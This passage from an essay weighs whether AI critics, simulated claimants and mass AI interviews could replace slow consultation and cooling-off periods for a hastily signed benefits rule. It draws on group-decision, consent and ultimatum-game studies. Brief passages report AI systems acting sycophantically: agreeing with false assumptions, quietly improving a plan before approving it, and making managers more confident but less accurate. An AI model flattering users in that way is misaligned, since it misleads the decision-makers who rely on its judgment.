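5. Officials change the plan, and the AI attacks the new version.

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends asking for the most likely failure, the most dangerous one and the biggest hidden assumption. It also warns that a model first asked to put a weak plan in its best form may fix the gaps without saying so, then judge the improved version and approve a plan that nobody proposed. The model might restate the minister's rule as "stop payments where a mismatch has no innocent explanation". That would be a much better rule, but the minister didn't sign it, so an official has to compare the two.

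Some evidence supports using many runs. *Generative AI Evaluation Strategic Decisions* compared AI and human expert rankings of 60 business models in each of two studies. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined AI rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that translates legal rules into a formal version, which a computer can search for ways to pay less tax. The prototype exposed loopholes in one worked example. The main bottleneck was the translation, which even the larger language models of the time did not do well enough. The disability rule is far simpler than a tax code, so it should be much easier to translate.

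### Experiments with AI critics

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, as a devil's advocate. In 120 small groups, people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a prediction from a much simpler AI model. In some groups the devil's advocate challenged the majority's opinion, and in others it challenged the simpler model's prediction. It either raised three challenges at the start or argued throughout the discussion.

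Only the critic that argued throughout against the simple model's prediction significantly improved the groups' accuracy. The improvement was small. If the critic made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. A critic that attacked the majority's opinion had no significant effect, which is discouraging for the minister, who wants a critic to challenge what people in the room already think.

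Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with GPT-5 in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation without being given those facts. After each message, it scored three possible moves from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, or arguing for an alternative. It made the highest-scoring move if the score was above 70.

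The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6 percent without AI to 56.5 percent with it. Córdova and colleagues did not test the three moves separately, so nobody knows how much the devil's advocacy contributed. Part of the improvement may have come from getting people to agree, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Together, the members had all the facts they needed. A similar system might get the official who handles changes of address to speak up, but it couldn't supply a fact that nobody present knows.

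AI can have the opposite effect when it isn't instructed to criticise. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

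*Beyond Black Boxes* reports an experiment from December 2024 in which 976 managers drew up plans for a start-up that would reduce restaurant food waste. Managers who used a purpose-built system of AI agents raised their own estimates of success by 3.3 percentage points more than managers working alone, but experts rated their plans no better. Ordinary GPT-4o improved the plans by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale and also made managers more confident.

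Researchers have only begun to compare the two uses of AI directly. *Beyond the Recommender* (Liu, Manson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of an experiment that compares an AI challenger with an AI that recommends what to do. Nobody seems to have published a finished experiment in which researchers use AI to red-team a government policy and then check whether the policy works better as a result.

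### Shared blind spots

Running a critic many times helps only if different runs can find different flaws. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each run catches 40 percent of the serious flaws in a plan. If every run has an independent chance of catching each flaw, ten runs together miss very few:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or less than 1 percent

Now suppose that 30 percent of the flaws depend on something the model can't know. Each run could still catch 40 percent of the total, by finding four-sevenths of the others. But ten runs would miss far more:

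0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.30, or 30 percent

An eleventh run would find almost nothing new, and the minister could easily take this as a sign that the search was complete.

For example, a local office might have agreed years ago to pay 2,000 homeless claimants through their hostels' bank accounts, and recorded this only on paper. An AI critic working from the two databases would flag these accounts as suspicious however many times it ran, but a clerk from that office would recognise them immediately.

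The risk is greater if the same model also drafted the plan, because it may well overlook the same problems when red-teaming the plan as it did when drafting it. CrowdStrike's validator passed the faulty update for a similar reason.

Chiang and colleagues deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences out of their simple model's training data. The model was right about only 48 percent of such defendants, compared with 66 percent of defendants overall. The devil's advocate improved decisions mainly on the kinds of cases the training data covered. It did not reliably stop groups from following the model's mistakes about the excluded group. Nobody had told the devil's advocate about the exclusion, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that this information might have helped.

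Using models from different companies should also help, though it is hard to say how much. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic rated the managers' plans. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two models scored 0.63 with each other on the plans' chances of success, while the models and the human experts scored only 0.25. This could mean that the models share assumptions that experts don't. But the researchers averaged ten ratings from each model, which removes random differences and could explain some of the agreement. The two models also scored only 0.07 with each other on the quality of the plans.

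The ministry could test its critic by planting known flaws in a plan. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) used this method on business scenarios. It distinguished models that accepted a false assumption, models that noted the problem but carried on, and models that challenged it. Such a test can show that a critic is too agreeable, but it can't measure how often the critic misses flaws that nobody at the ministry has thought of.

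Human red teams have blind spots too, particularly if everyone comes from the same department. An AI critic has been trained on accounts of many other governments' mistakes. It would probably flag from the start that moving house causes mismatches, which a team of fraud investigators might forget. To find the hostels, it would need different evidence, such as old complaint letters or a conversation with local staff.

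### Which objection would stop the plan

A critic may find a plan's fatal flaw but list it among so many others that the planners overlook it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons they gave, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs.

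An AI critic can easily produce so many objections that the decisive one is hard to find. In a list of 400, it might be number 212, between a spelling mistake and a warning about bad publicity. The AI can rank the objections by likelihood and harm, but the ranking depends on the same knowledge as the objections, so a gap in that knowledge could distort both.

It may be more useful to ask what would settle each objection and how long that would take:

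| Objection | How to settle it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving house causes the same mismatch as fraud | Compare the flagged claims with change-of-address records | One evening |
| Letters will go to old addresses | Check which database supplies the address | Minutes |
| Many claimants are too ill to reply in time | Write to a sample without stopping payments | Three weeks |
| Fraudsters will correct their details | Keep checking for fraud after the rule starts | Months |

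If the records show that 60,000 of the 90,000 people have recently moved, the minister can drop the rule tonight and ignore the other 399 objections. AI agents could do that comparison themselves. Red-teaming can also produce the last two questions in minutes, but it doesn't speed up the answers.

### A critic with nothing at stake

An official who tells an angry minister that the rule is a mistake may be risking a promotion, which gives the minister some reason to listen. The minister doesn't have that reason to listen to an AI critic, knowing that it was instructed to object and has nothing to lose.

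Ignoring it can even be rational. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 40 percent chance that the rule is unsound. A trusted colleague objects strongly to 60 percent of unsound plans and 10 percent of sound ones. If this colleague objects, the chance that the rule is unsound rises to 80 percent:

(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

An AI critic told to attack might object strongly to 99 percent of unsound plans and 90 percent of sound ones. Its objection would raise the chance that a plan is unsound only from 40 to about 42 percent. Because the objection alone is almost no evidence, the critic's case has to rest on facts that somebody can check. This doesn't fully explain Nemeth's results, because her dissenters all used the same arguments and people still thought harder when the dissenter was sincere.

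An AI critic's persistence can also make it less useful. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the devil's advocate sometimes repeated the same argument until people ignored it. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". The groups with the most effective critic were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, so a minister might well switch off a critic that was helping.

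But an AI critic has no superior to fear, which may be its greatest advantage inside a ministry. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member doubted that the AI was worth the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same. Another said it made them feel less isolated, because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". If the AI is the first to mention people who have moved house, the official who handles changes of address may find it easier to agree aloud, and the minister would then hear the objection from someone who believes it.

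## Objections from the people affected

Claimants can also object for themselves. Suppose Ruth, one of the 90,000, has severe arthritis and moved house in March. When her payments stop, she writes to the ministry. Her objection works in four ways:

- It gives information. She told the housing office about her move but not the benefits office, so the two databases hold different addresses.
- It gives a reason. Moving house is not evidence of fraud, so the rule is unfair to everyone who has moved.
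- It exercises a right to be heard. She tells the ministry that it should have asked her before it stopped her money.
- It applies pressure. She has appealed and sent a copy of the letter to her member of Parliament, so the minister may have to back down without being convinced.

Reasons are the easiest of these for AI to replace, because an argument is equally good whoever makes it. An AI critic can immediately point out that moving house isn't fraud, although the minister may think harder about the same objection from someone who means it.

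The information in objections is harder to replace. Suppose the ministry learns from a good sample that 60 percent of the flagged claims are genuine. That is 54,000 people, which may be enough to make the minister drop the rule. But if the minister still wants to catch the other 36,000, the ministry has to work out which claims are genuine, and it can't do that from an average. Ruth's letter helps because an official can check whether she really moved in March.

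### Imagining what other people would say

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued for imagining people's objections long before anyone could simulate a claimant. Many theorists of democracy hold that a decision is legitimate only if it results from a free and equal discussion among everyone it affects. Goodin (2003), in *Democratic Deliberation Within*, replies that millions of people cannot hold such a discussion. He proposes moving much of it into each person's head, where other people are "imaginatively present" instead of "conversationally present". In his book *Reflective Democracy*, he suggests that people imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about, and ask what those others would say about a proposal.

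An AI system could do this for 90,000 people in a night, drawing on far more reading than any minister has done. Klosko, in *Democracy and Liberty*, warns that Goodin's plan removes the most distinctive part of democratic deliberation, that people deliberate with each other. But Goodin has some evidence that deliberating together matters less than it seems to.

The evidence comes from a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia. Twelve randomly selected residents spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through coastal rainforest. They ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports that the number of jurors who ranked closure first rose from two at the start to seven at the end, while the number who ranked it last fell from seven to zero.

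The jurors also filled in a survey on the third evening, after visiting the road and hearing the witnesses but before the final day of discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that attitudes had changed more by then than they did during the discussion. They credit much of that earlier change to private reflection. One juror said the site visit hadn't taught them "much new" but had been good for thinking about the bigger issues.

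If most of the benefit of a consultation comes from information and quiet thought, a good brief could perhaps replace it, because a minister could read the brief and think it over in one evening.

During those first three days, however, the jurors questioned engineers, scientists, mayors and a local councillor, and talked among themselves before each round of questions. One witness explained that residents used the track to reach cheaper shops in the south. A juror's question then raised the possibility that Cooktown, in the other direction, was cheaper once they counted the cost of the journey. A written brief could not have responded to the jurors' questions. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of contact with other people, and it involved only twelve jurors and one road. Niemeyer later put more weight on the group, endorsing in *How Deliberation Happens* the view that people reason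 poorly alone but not in groups.

The jurors also never met most of the people who depended on the track. Between 700 and 900 people lived in two isolated villages at its northern end. The organisers had planned to take the jury there, but the bus ran late and turned back 10 kilometres short, on a steep stretch of road in the forest. Getting out at that spot made several jurors more concerned about the rainforest. Niemeyer and Blamey suggest that a visit to the villages could have strengthened the residents' case in the same way.

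Two community groups refused to give evidence because they distrusted the process and feared the result. The councillor spoke for the area instead, and a university lecturer gave an Indigenous perspective. The jurors considered the residents, but most still chose to close the track. Those who favoured closure wanted the government to improve the other road out. Nobody knows whether hearing from more residents would have changed the jury's decision.

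Real contact may also lead people to imagine others properly. In *Seeing the Other Side*, Muradova (2020) studied the Irish Citizens' Assembly using interviews and survey data, and also ran a laboratory experiment. She argues that people start to picture other lives when a forum includes diverse views and its members tell stories as well as give arguments.

### Imagining compared with asking

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people should not aim to imagine themselves in another person's place. *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other* (La Caze, 2008) summarises her argument that people's life histories and social positions differ too much for them to understand each other's experiences this way. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (Young, 1997) calls the relationship between people asymmetrical because their positions are not interchangeable, even though they owe each other the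 same respect. A minister who tries to imagine losing Ruth's income may well picture losing a salary while still having savings, healthy hands and a friend who is a lawyer.

La Caze accepts that there is an asymmetry but finds problems in Young's account of respectful relationships, which Young compares to wonder and to giving a gift. La Caze argues that self-respect complicates this account, using friendship and political representation as examples. La Caze and Young disagree about what should replace swapping places, so La Caze's objections don't support the minister's method.

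Ervin's *Who gets to live?* describes the original draft of an Oregon health plan that ranked several hundred medical conditions and drew a line below which the state would not pay for treatment. To help set the ranking, officials would telephone 1,001 residents and ask how they perceived the quality of life of someone with each condition. Ervin objects that treatment would then depend on other people's perceptions instead of medical need. The officials could have asked people who had the conditions the same question.

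*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's view makes people better at predicting it. Participants tried, for example, to read emotions from faces, spot fake smiles, tell who was lying or guess what a spouse would enjoy. The researchers told some of them to put themselves in the other person's shoes. About two-thirds of people in a separate survey expected this to help, but the experiments gave no consistent evidence that it did, and overall it made participants slightly less accurate. The instruction did make them rely less on their own opinions, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

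The last experiment added a group who could simply ask. It involved 104 couples. One partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale, after five minutes of preparation in most groups:

| Preparation | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Writing about a day in the partner's life, as if they were the partner | 3.95 | 13.48 |
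| Asking the partner about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asking the partner about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asking the partner about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

The difference between 4.90 and 3.95 could easily be due to chance, but the guesses of those who imagined their partner's day were, on average, significantly further from the answers than the guesses of those who used any strategy they liked. These couples had been together for ten years on average, whereas the minister has never met Ruth.

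The right-hand column may be more worrying for the minister, because it shows that everyone was far too confident. Those who had only imagined their partner's day felt about as well informed as those who had asked. A minister who has read simulated complaints may likewise feel just as well informed as one who has spoken to claimants.

Asking made people more accurate only about the statements that the couples had discussed. Eyal and colleagues had expected this because the answers to their statements were unrelated. In real life, one answer often gives a clue to another. But an official who telephones claimants about their rent may still learn nothing about the homeless people whose money goes through a hostel's bank account.

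It isn't obvious whether consulting an AI simulation is more like imagining someone's perspective or asking them about it. The participants who imagined their partner's day received no new information, but a minister who consults a language model may, because the model draws on what millions of people have written about illness, debt and dealing with officials. In that respect, using the model resembles asking. It is also close to Goodin's hope of making people's imaginations better informed.

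But none of those millions of people has commented on this rule, which the minister wrote this afternoon, and Ruth may not be among them. To predict Ruth's answer, the model has to extrapolate from what others wrote about different subjects, much as the participants extrapolated from what they knew of their partners.

Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with people, then had the agents extrapolate from what those people said. The interviews helped the agents predict attitudes but not choices in economic games. This is to be expected from Eyal's results, because the benefit of asking should fade as new questions become less like the old ones. AI can probably extrapolate further than a spouse can, since it can use many weak connections between answers. But this is still imagining, even if it is very well informed. Asking Ruth means putting the question to her and letting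 her answer overrule the prediction.

### Whether hypothetical consent counts

Ruth also complains that nobody asked her. A defender of simulation might reply that the ministry knew what she would have said, or even that she would have accepted the rule if she had understood how much the gang was stealing. This reply appeals to hypothetical consent, meaning consent someone would have given in other circumstances.

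The best-known objection to relying on hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains the reasoning behind this objection. Consent is a power that people use to change what others may do to them or their property. A power has no effect until its owner uses it, so consent that someone would have given but didn't changes nothing.

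According to Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, Dworkin's objection has led social contract theorists to concentrate on using hypothetical agreement to justify principles and to avoid the question of how it could bind anyone.

Enoch raises another problem. Hypothetical consent may add nothing to the justification for a rule, even when it seems to matter. Suppose the rule is acceptable because claimants would agree to it, and they would agree because it protects the money that pays their benefits. Then protecting that money is what makes the rule acceptable, and the minister could give that reason directly without mentioning the imaginary agreement.

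Yet hypothetical consent sometimes seems to matter. Enoch's main example is an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for this, but here it seems enough that the patient would have given it. Suppose there are two such patients, and one belongs to a religion that forbids transfusions and would have refused. The medical reasons are the same for both, but many people would think the doctor should treat them differently.

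To explain such cases, Enoch separates two things that people value about autonomy, nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation means, roughly, that what happens to people fits their own deepest commitments. Sovereignty means that they are the ones who decide. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, because a doctor who knows what a patient would have wanted can act in keeping with the patient's values, but it cannot serve sovereignty, because the patient has decided nothing. Enoch also considers and rejects the reply that the patient's commitments then provide the whole justification, which would make the consent superfluous again.

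The transfusion case persuades partly because the patient can't answer, whereas the ministry could telephone Ruth. The ministry doesn't need her consent, since governments may change benefit rules against recipients' wishes. She is asking for something weaker, a chance to reply before the ministry applies the rule to her. But as with consent, only she can exercise the right to reply.

### What a perfect simulation would leave out

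Suppose an AI system could predict, word for word, every claimant's letter and every response they would send to the ministry's reply. Suppose also that the minister reads a fair summary of these predictions tonight and makes the same changes to the rule that the real letters would have led to.

The minister now has all the information and all the reasons, and nobody had to lose income to provide them. The requirement of nonalienation is largely met too. For example, if Ruth would hate the ministry calling her daughter, the ministry knows not to call.

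Ruth still hasn't decided anything. She might have chosen to keep her diagnosis to herself and rely on her tenancy agreement, or she might have written an angry letter and then thrown it away. Even if the system predicts those choices too, the ministry is the one acting on them, and it has learned private things she never chose to tell it.

Someone who cares only about outcomes can reply that Ruth gets the same treatment either way, so she has lost nothing. This disagreement is about values, so more accurate prediction can't settle it. If a court predicted a defendant's testimony perfectly and convicted without letting the defendant speak, the verdict would be the same as after a full trial, but many people would still say the court had wronged the defendant. Anyone who agrees should doubt that delay was valuable only for what it produced.

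A predicted appeal also obliges nobody to act, whereas a real one can force a tribunal to rule on Ruth's case. A forecast of 40,000 appeals might well persuade the minister to drop the rule, but only because 40,000 people can actually appeal. If the ministry abolished appeals because the simulation had already accounted for them, the correct forecast would fall to zero and the minister would no longer have to worry about appeals.

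An accurate simulation can even weaken the people it simulates. Luo and colleagues warn that such models have a "dual use". The same simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government design better services for them or find the harshest way to enforce deportations. Similarly, a ministry that can predict every complaint can also predict who would never complain, and could cut those people off first.

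People can also object by refusing to take part, as the two community groups in Queensland did. Their absence left an obvious gap in the evidence, which Niemeyer and Blamey discuss. A simulation would have filled the gap with testimony that the groups declined to give.

Pressure does not always help the right people. In the Bloomfield dispute, both sides campaigned for years with powerful images that went beyond the evidence. Environmental groups warned that soil from the track was damaging the coral reef, although researchers had looked for damage and found none. Organised groups can usually get more attention than people who are ill at home. Valid complaints can also fail completely, as they did for years under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from people who had received benefits.

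The case for simulation is strongest when a person can't object at all. Some of the flagged claimants are too ill to open their post, so they are rather like the unconscious patient. If a simulation predicts that they would object, the ministry has a good reason to keep paying them until somebody can visit, but a prediction that they wouldn't object is a poor reason to stop. If the ministry keeps paying them by mistake, they can still speak later, whereas if they lose their income, they could become homeless before they get the chance.

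### Conditions for simulating people

Luo and colleagues propose three rules for governments that want to use simulated people:

1. Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.
2. Do not simulate people without their participation.
3. Do not simulate without accountability.

The people affected worry that once a simulation enters the official record, officials can treat it as established fact in later decisions, even if its makers called it provisional. It can also turn a political question, such as what society owes people who are too ill to work, into a technical one that only the modelling team can argue about. If a minister's simulation predicts few appeals, a member of Parliament who doubts the figure may have no way to challenge it.

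For Luo and colleagues, the people being simulated have to participate at three stages, and inviting their comments on a finished simulation is not enough. When the modellers design the simulation, these people help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour. For the disability rule, claimants might insist on measuring missed meals as well as money saved. When the modellers validate the simulation, they compare it with what the community reports as well as with government records. Before anyone uses the results, the community receives them in plain language, with an account of what the model can't capture and a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation.

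Accountability requires a public record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked it. The body that paid for it should not control the checking. People also need a formal way to challenge how the government uses it. American law already offers remedies when a policy harms protected groups more than others, but Luo and colleagues point out that a court needs a decision it can trace to somebody. Ruth has nobody to sue if the developer blames the ministry and the ministry blames the model.

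These are proposals from a short workshop paper, and nobody seems to have tested them together. Luo and colleagues want modellers to count any difference between the simulation and the community's own reports as a failure of the model. That looks too strong, because people can be wrong about how they will behave, and it may be unclear who speaks for a community. In Queensland, Niemeyer and Blamey noted that power relationships inside one of the villages had distorted the messages coming from it.

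The proposals also take time, which matters for the substitution argument. Claimants can't help design a simulation, check it and contest its results in one evening. The ministry could do much of the work long before any minister is angry, by building a model of benefit claimants with their help. But the claimants would still need time to see what the model predicts for this particular rule and to respond. If the ministry can't meet the conditions for a group, Luo and colleagues would have it leave that group out of the simulation and say so prominently. For the disability rule, that might exclude most of the people concerned.

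### Asking 90,000 people at once

AI can also speed up asking affected people for their views. Goodin turned to imagining those views because a mass society can't talk to everyone, but doing so is becoming easier. Park's AI interviewer held so many two-hour conversations that one human interviewer working six hours a day would have needed about 350 working days for them. The answers helped predict attitudes, but the participants were helping researchers to imitate them, and no decision about their lives depended on what they said.

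The ministry's interviews could be much shorter. Fifteen minutes with each of the 90,000 claimants comes to 22,500 hours. A team of 100 staff, each on the phone six hours a day, would need about seven and a half weeks. An AI system that could hold 2,000 calls at once would need a little over 11 hours. It could also ask follow-up questions, which a form can't do. When Ruth says she moved in March, the system can ask which office she told.

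AI speeds up the work on the files, but it doesn't help claimants answer any faster. Ruth has to find her tenancy agreement, another claimant is in hospital, and another wants to talk to a daughter first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70 percent can give a full answer on the first day, another 20 percent within a week, and most of the rest within three weeks. The hearing then takes three weeks instead of the nine months that staff would have spent on the files, and claimants still speak for themselves.

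The effect of claimants' answers depends on what the ministry has promised to do with them. If it keeps paying each claimant until an official has considered the reply, Ruth's call protects her directly. If the AI only collects comments for a briefing, claimants give information and reasons but have no power over the result.

Barnett and colleagues used the weaker arrangement to assess policies on AI in the media. Members of the public strongly supported government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, for example, rating their agreement at 5.8 out of 7 on average. The researchers acted as the expert panel, and at least one of them judged this measure legally or technically infeasible. The method records both judgments, so anyone can see where the public and the experts disagreed, but whoever runs it could set the weight on public support to zero. Barnett and colleagues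 intend such simulations to "support, never replace" decision-makers, and the participants have no vote.

The minister can't read 90,000 transcripts either. An AI system would have to summarise them, which would give it some of the influence the Tang eunuchs had over what the emperor saw. A summary of the most common complaints would show that people have moved house, but could easily leave out the one hostel manager who explains why 2,000 homeless claimants share a few bank accounts. The ministry could tell the system to search separately for rare explanations that would affect many people. It could also publish the summary and let claimants point out what is missing, as Luo and colleagues recommend for simulations.

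Some people will not talk to an AI interviewer. An unexpected call from a machine that asks about an address and a bank account sounds like a scam, and claimants who have learned to be careful will hang up. If the ministry treats their silence as a sign of fraud, it will punish them for being sensible. Sending someone to their door would be better, though for a few thousand people this could take longer than all the telephone calls.

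## Cooling off and thinking again

An AI system can ring every claimant in half a day, but the minister who signed the rule will still be furious about the newspaper story. Over nine months, the minister would have calmed down without anyone arranging it. If a brief arrives at nine o'clock the same evening, the minister may read it mainly for reasons to go ahead. To replace this part of the delay, AI would have to calm the minister down, or get the minister to think again while still angry. Whether it can do either depends on whether tempers cool because time passes or because of something people usually do in that time.

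### The ultimatum game

Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which two strangers divide a sum of money, such as 10 euros. The proposer offers the responder a share, and both receive their shares only if the responder accepts. Otherwise neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept a single euro. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, responders accept almost every fair offer but often reject offers of less than 40 percent of the sum. They reject significantly fewer when they believe they are playing against a computer, which suggests that they are punishing a person for treating them unfairly.

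The minister's order is similar, because the minister accepts a loss to punish someone. But rejecting an offer hurts only the two players, while the rule mostly hurts people who had nothing to do with the fraud. Anger is also only one of the emotions involved. *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* found that sadness, disappointment and disgust were all more closely associated with rejecting an offer than anger was.

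### Ten minutes and a whole day

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students at Maastricht University play the game for 10 euros. Every responder saw the offer immediately. In one version, responders decided at once and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. In the other, they filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes. The delay raised acceptance of 1-euro offers from 0 to 66 percent and of 2-euro offers from 16 to 75 percent. It made no clear difference to acceptance of higher offers.

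Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a much longer wait in an online experiment with 1,250 participants. Proposers could offer 5 or 2 units out of 10. After responders had decided, they learned that they would get an email 24 hours later with a chance to change their minds. Some pairs played for cash, at one euro per unit. Others played for tickets in a lottery with six prizes of 500 euros. A ticket was also worth one euro on average, but the large prizes were meant to make the stakes feel higher.

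| | Grimm and Mengel | Oechssler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | About 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Activity during the wait | A questionnaire | Ordinary life |
| Comparison | Different people decided with and without a wait | The same people decided twice |
| Knew about the wait in advance | Yes | No |
| Rejected 2 out of 10 without a wait | 84% | 42.6% (cash), 27.7% (lottery) |
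| Rejected 2 out of 10 after the wait | 25% | 39.4% (cash), 20.5% (lottery) |

A ten-minute delay seems to have had a far larger effect than a delay of a whole day, which is odd if time itself cools people's tempers. Chance may explain part of the difference. Grimm and Mengel had only 42 responders in each version, and only some of them received low offers. The effect they found is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is very uncertain.

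The timing of the wait probably matters too. Grimm and Mengel's responders waited before deciding, while those in Oechssler and colleagues' larger experiment had to reverse a decision they had already made. People may dislike contradicting themselves, so Oechssler and colleagues regard their result as a minimum. The minister has already signed and may have told reporters. If the same reluctance applies, a wait before signing would do more good than an equally long one afterwards.

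Even the lottery result rests on few people. Eleven responders switched from rejecting the unfair offer to accepting it, and three switched the other way. If waiting had no effect, a split at least this lopsided towards acceptance would occur about 3 percent of the time, and one this lopsided in either direction about 6 percent. With cash, nine switched to accepting and six to rejecting.

The responders' explanations suggest why the stakes mattered. Nine of the eleven who changed their minds wrote something like "two lottery tickets are better than none". One responder wrote that the second time, "I thought of nothing but myself". At the final decision, people who had received unfair offers still reported more anger than people with fair ones, and they were about as angry over lottery tickets as over cash. So a day did not remove the anger, but the prizes gave people a reason to set it aside.

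This is less reassuring for the claimants than it sounds, because the responders gained personally by calming down, whereas the minister may gain most by looking tough. A minister who thinks coolly about self-interest could therefore decide to keep the rule.

### What people do while they wait

The ultimatum experiments can't easily separate the effect of fading anger from that of further thought. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) separated the effect of thought from that of passing time, but they studied the temptation to put off work rather than anger.

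In the first experiment, 122 online workers had to complete a series of tasks over two one-hour periods. Putting tasks off until the second period usually meant doing more of them in total. When people chose straight after learning this, they did all the work in the first period in 46 percent of cases. When they had to wait an hour before choosing, the figure was 73 percent.

Another group also waited an hour but learned about the choice only at the end. They divided the work much as people who had not waited did. Waiting an hour therefore made little difference unless people knew what they would have to decide.

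Imas and colleagues replicated the main result in a laboratory, where participants could not talk to anyone or look anything up. Right after choosing, participants also answered questions that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Those who had waited did no better, which suggests that they had thought about the choice itself rather than becoming more careful in general. The researchers then tried a waiting period in a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for one bag of flour, plus another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Of those who could use the coupon the same day, 25 percent redeemed it at the first opportunity, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait until the next day and whose bonus schedule also started a day later.

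These results help the case for substitution. If waiting works because people use the time to think about their choice, an AI system might get the minister to do that thinking in ten minutes. But the participants in these experiments weren't angry, and none of them received help with thinking.

Grimm and Mengel's result points in the other direction, because their responders spent the wait answering unrelated questions. Some named their favourite colour, some solved IQ-style puzzles, and some gave opinions on social justice. Their anger may have faded by itself, or they may have kept thinking about the offer as they wrote. The puzzles should have left the least room to think about the offer, yet acceptance did not differ significantly between the questionnaires. But the groups were so small that the experiment would have detected only a very large difference.

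### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make people wait several days between buying a handgun and receiving it. This is a cooling-off period, a required wait between forming an intention and acting on it. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared deaths before and after states changed these laws, going back to 1970, and estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by roughly 17 percent. They also used a federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states from 1994. This makes it less likely that the estimate reflects states adopting waiting periods when violence was already falling. In *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation*, his testimony to Vermont's legislature, Luca (2020) put the reduction in gun suicides at roughly 7 to 11 percent.

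Other researchers disagree about the homicides. Griffin Edwards and colleagues found that waiting periods prevent suicides but not homicides, according to UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*. In Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*, the crime researcher Phil Cook said the science now deserved "a B or B-plus".

The stakes here are far higher than in a game for 10 euros, but the laws don't only give buyers time to calm down. They also keep buyers from using the gun the night they buy it, however angry or desperate they are. A conversation with an AI system might calm a buyer just as well, but if it failed, the buyer would still have the gun. Similarly, a minister who agrees to talk to an AI coach could still issue the order at any moment.

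### Telling someone you are angry

Anger can also weaken somewhat without a wait. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, let some responders in the ultimatum game send the proposer a message about their feelings at the same time as they accepted or rejected the offer. These responders rejected unfair offers significantly less often than those who could not send a message. Responders seem to reject offers partly to tell the proposer that the offer was unfair, and a message lets them do that without giving up their share of the money.

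*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the other player has to receive the message for expressing emotions to reduce punishment. Participants could invest 30 cents in a joint venture or invest nothing. If one player invested and the other didn't, the investor lost 10 cents and the other gained 20. Participants could then punish their partner, paying one cent for every 10 cents they took away.

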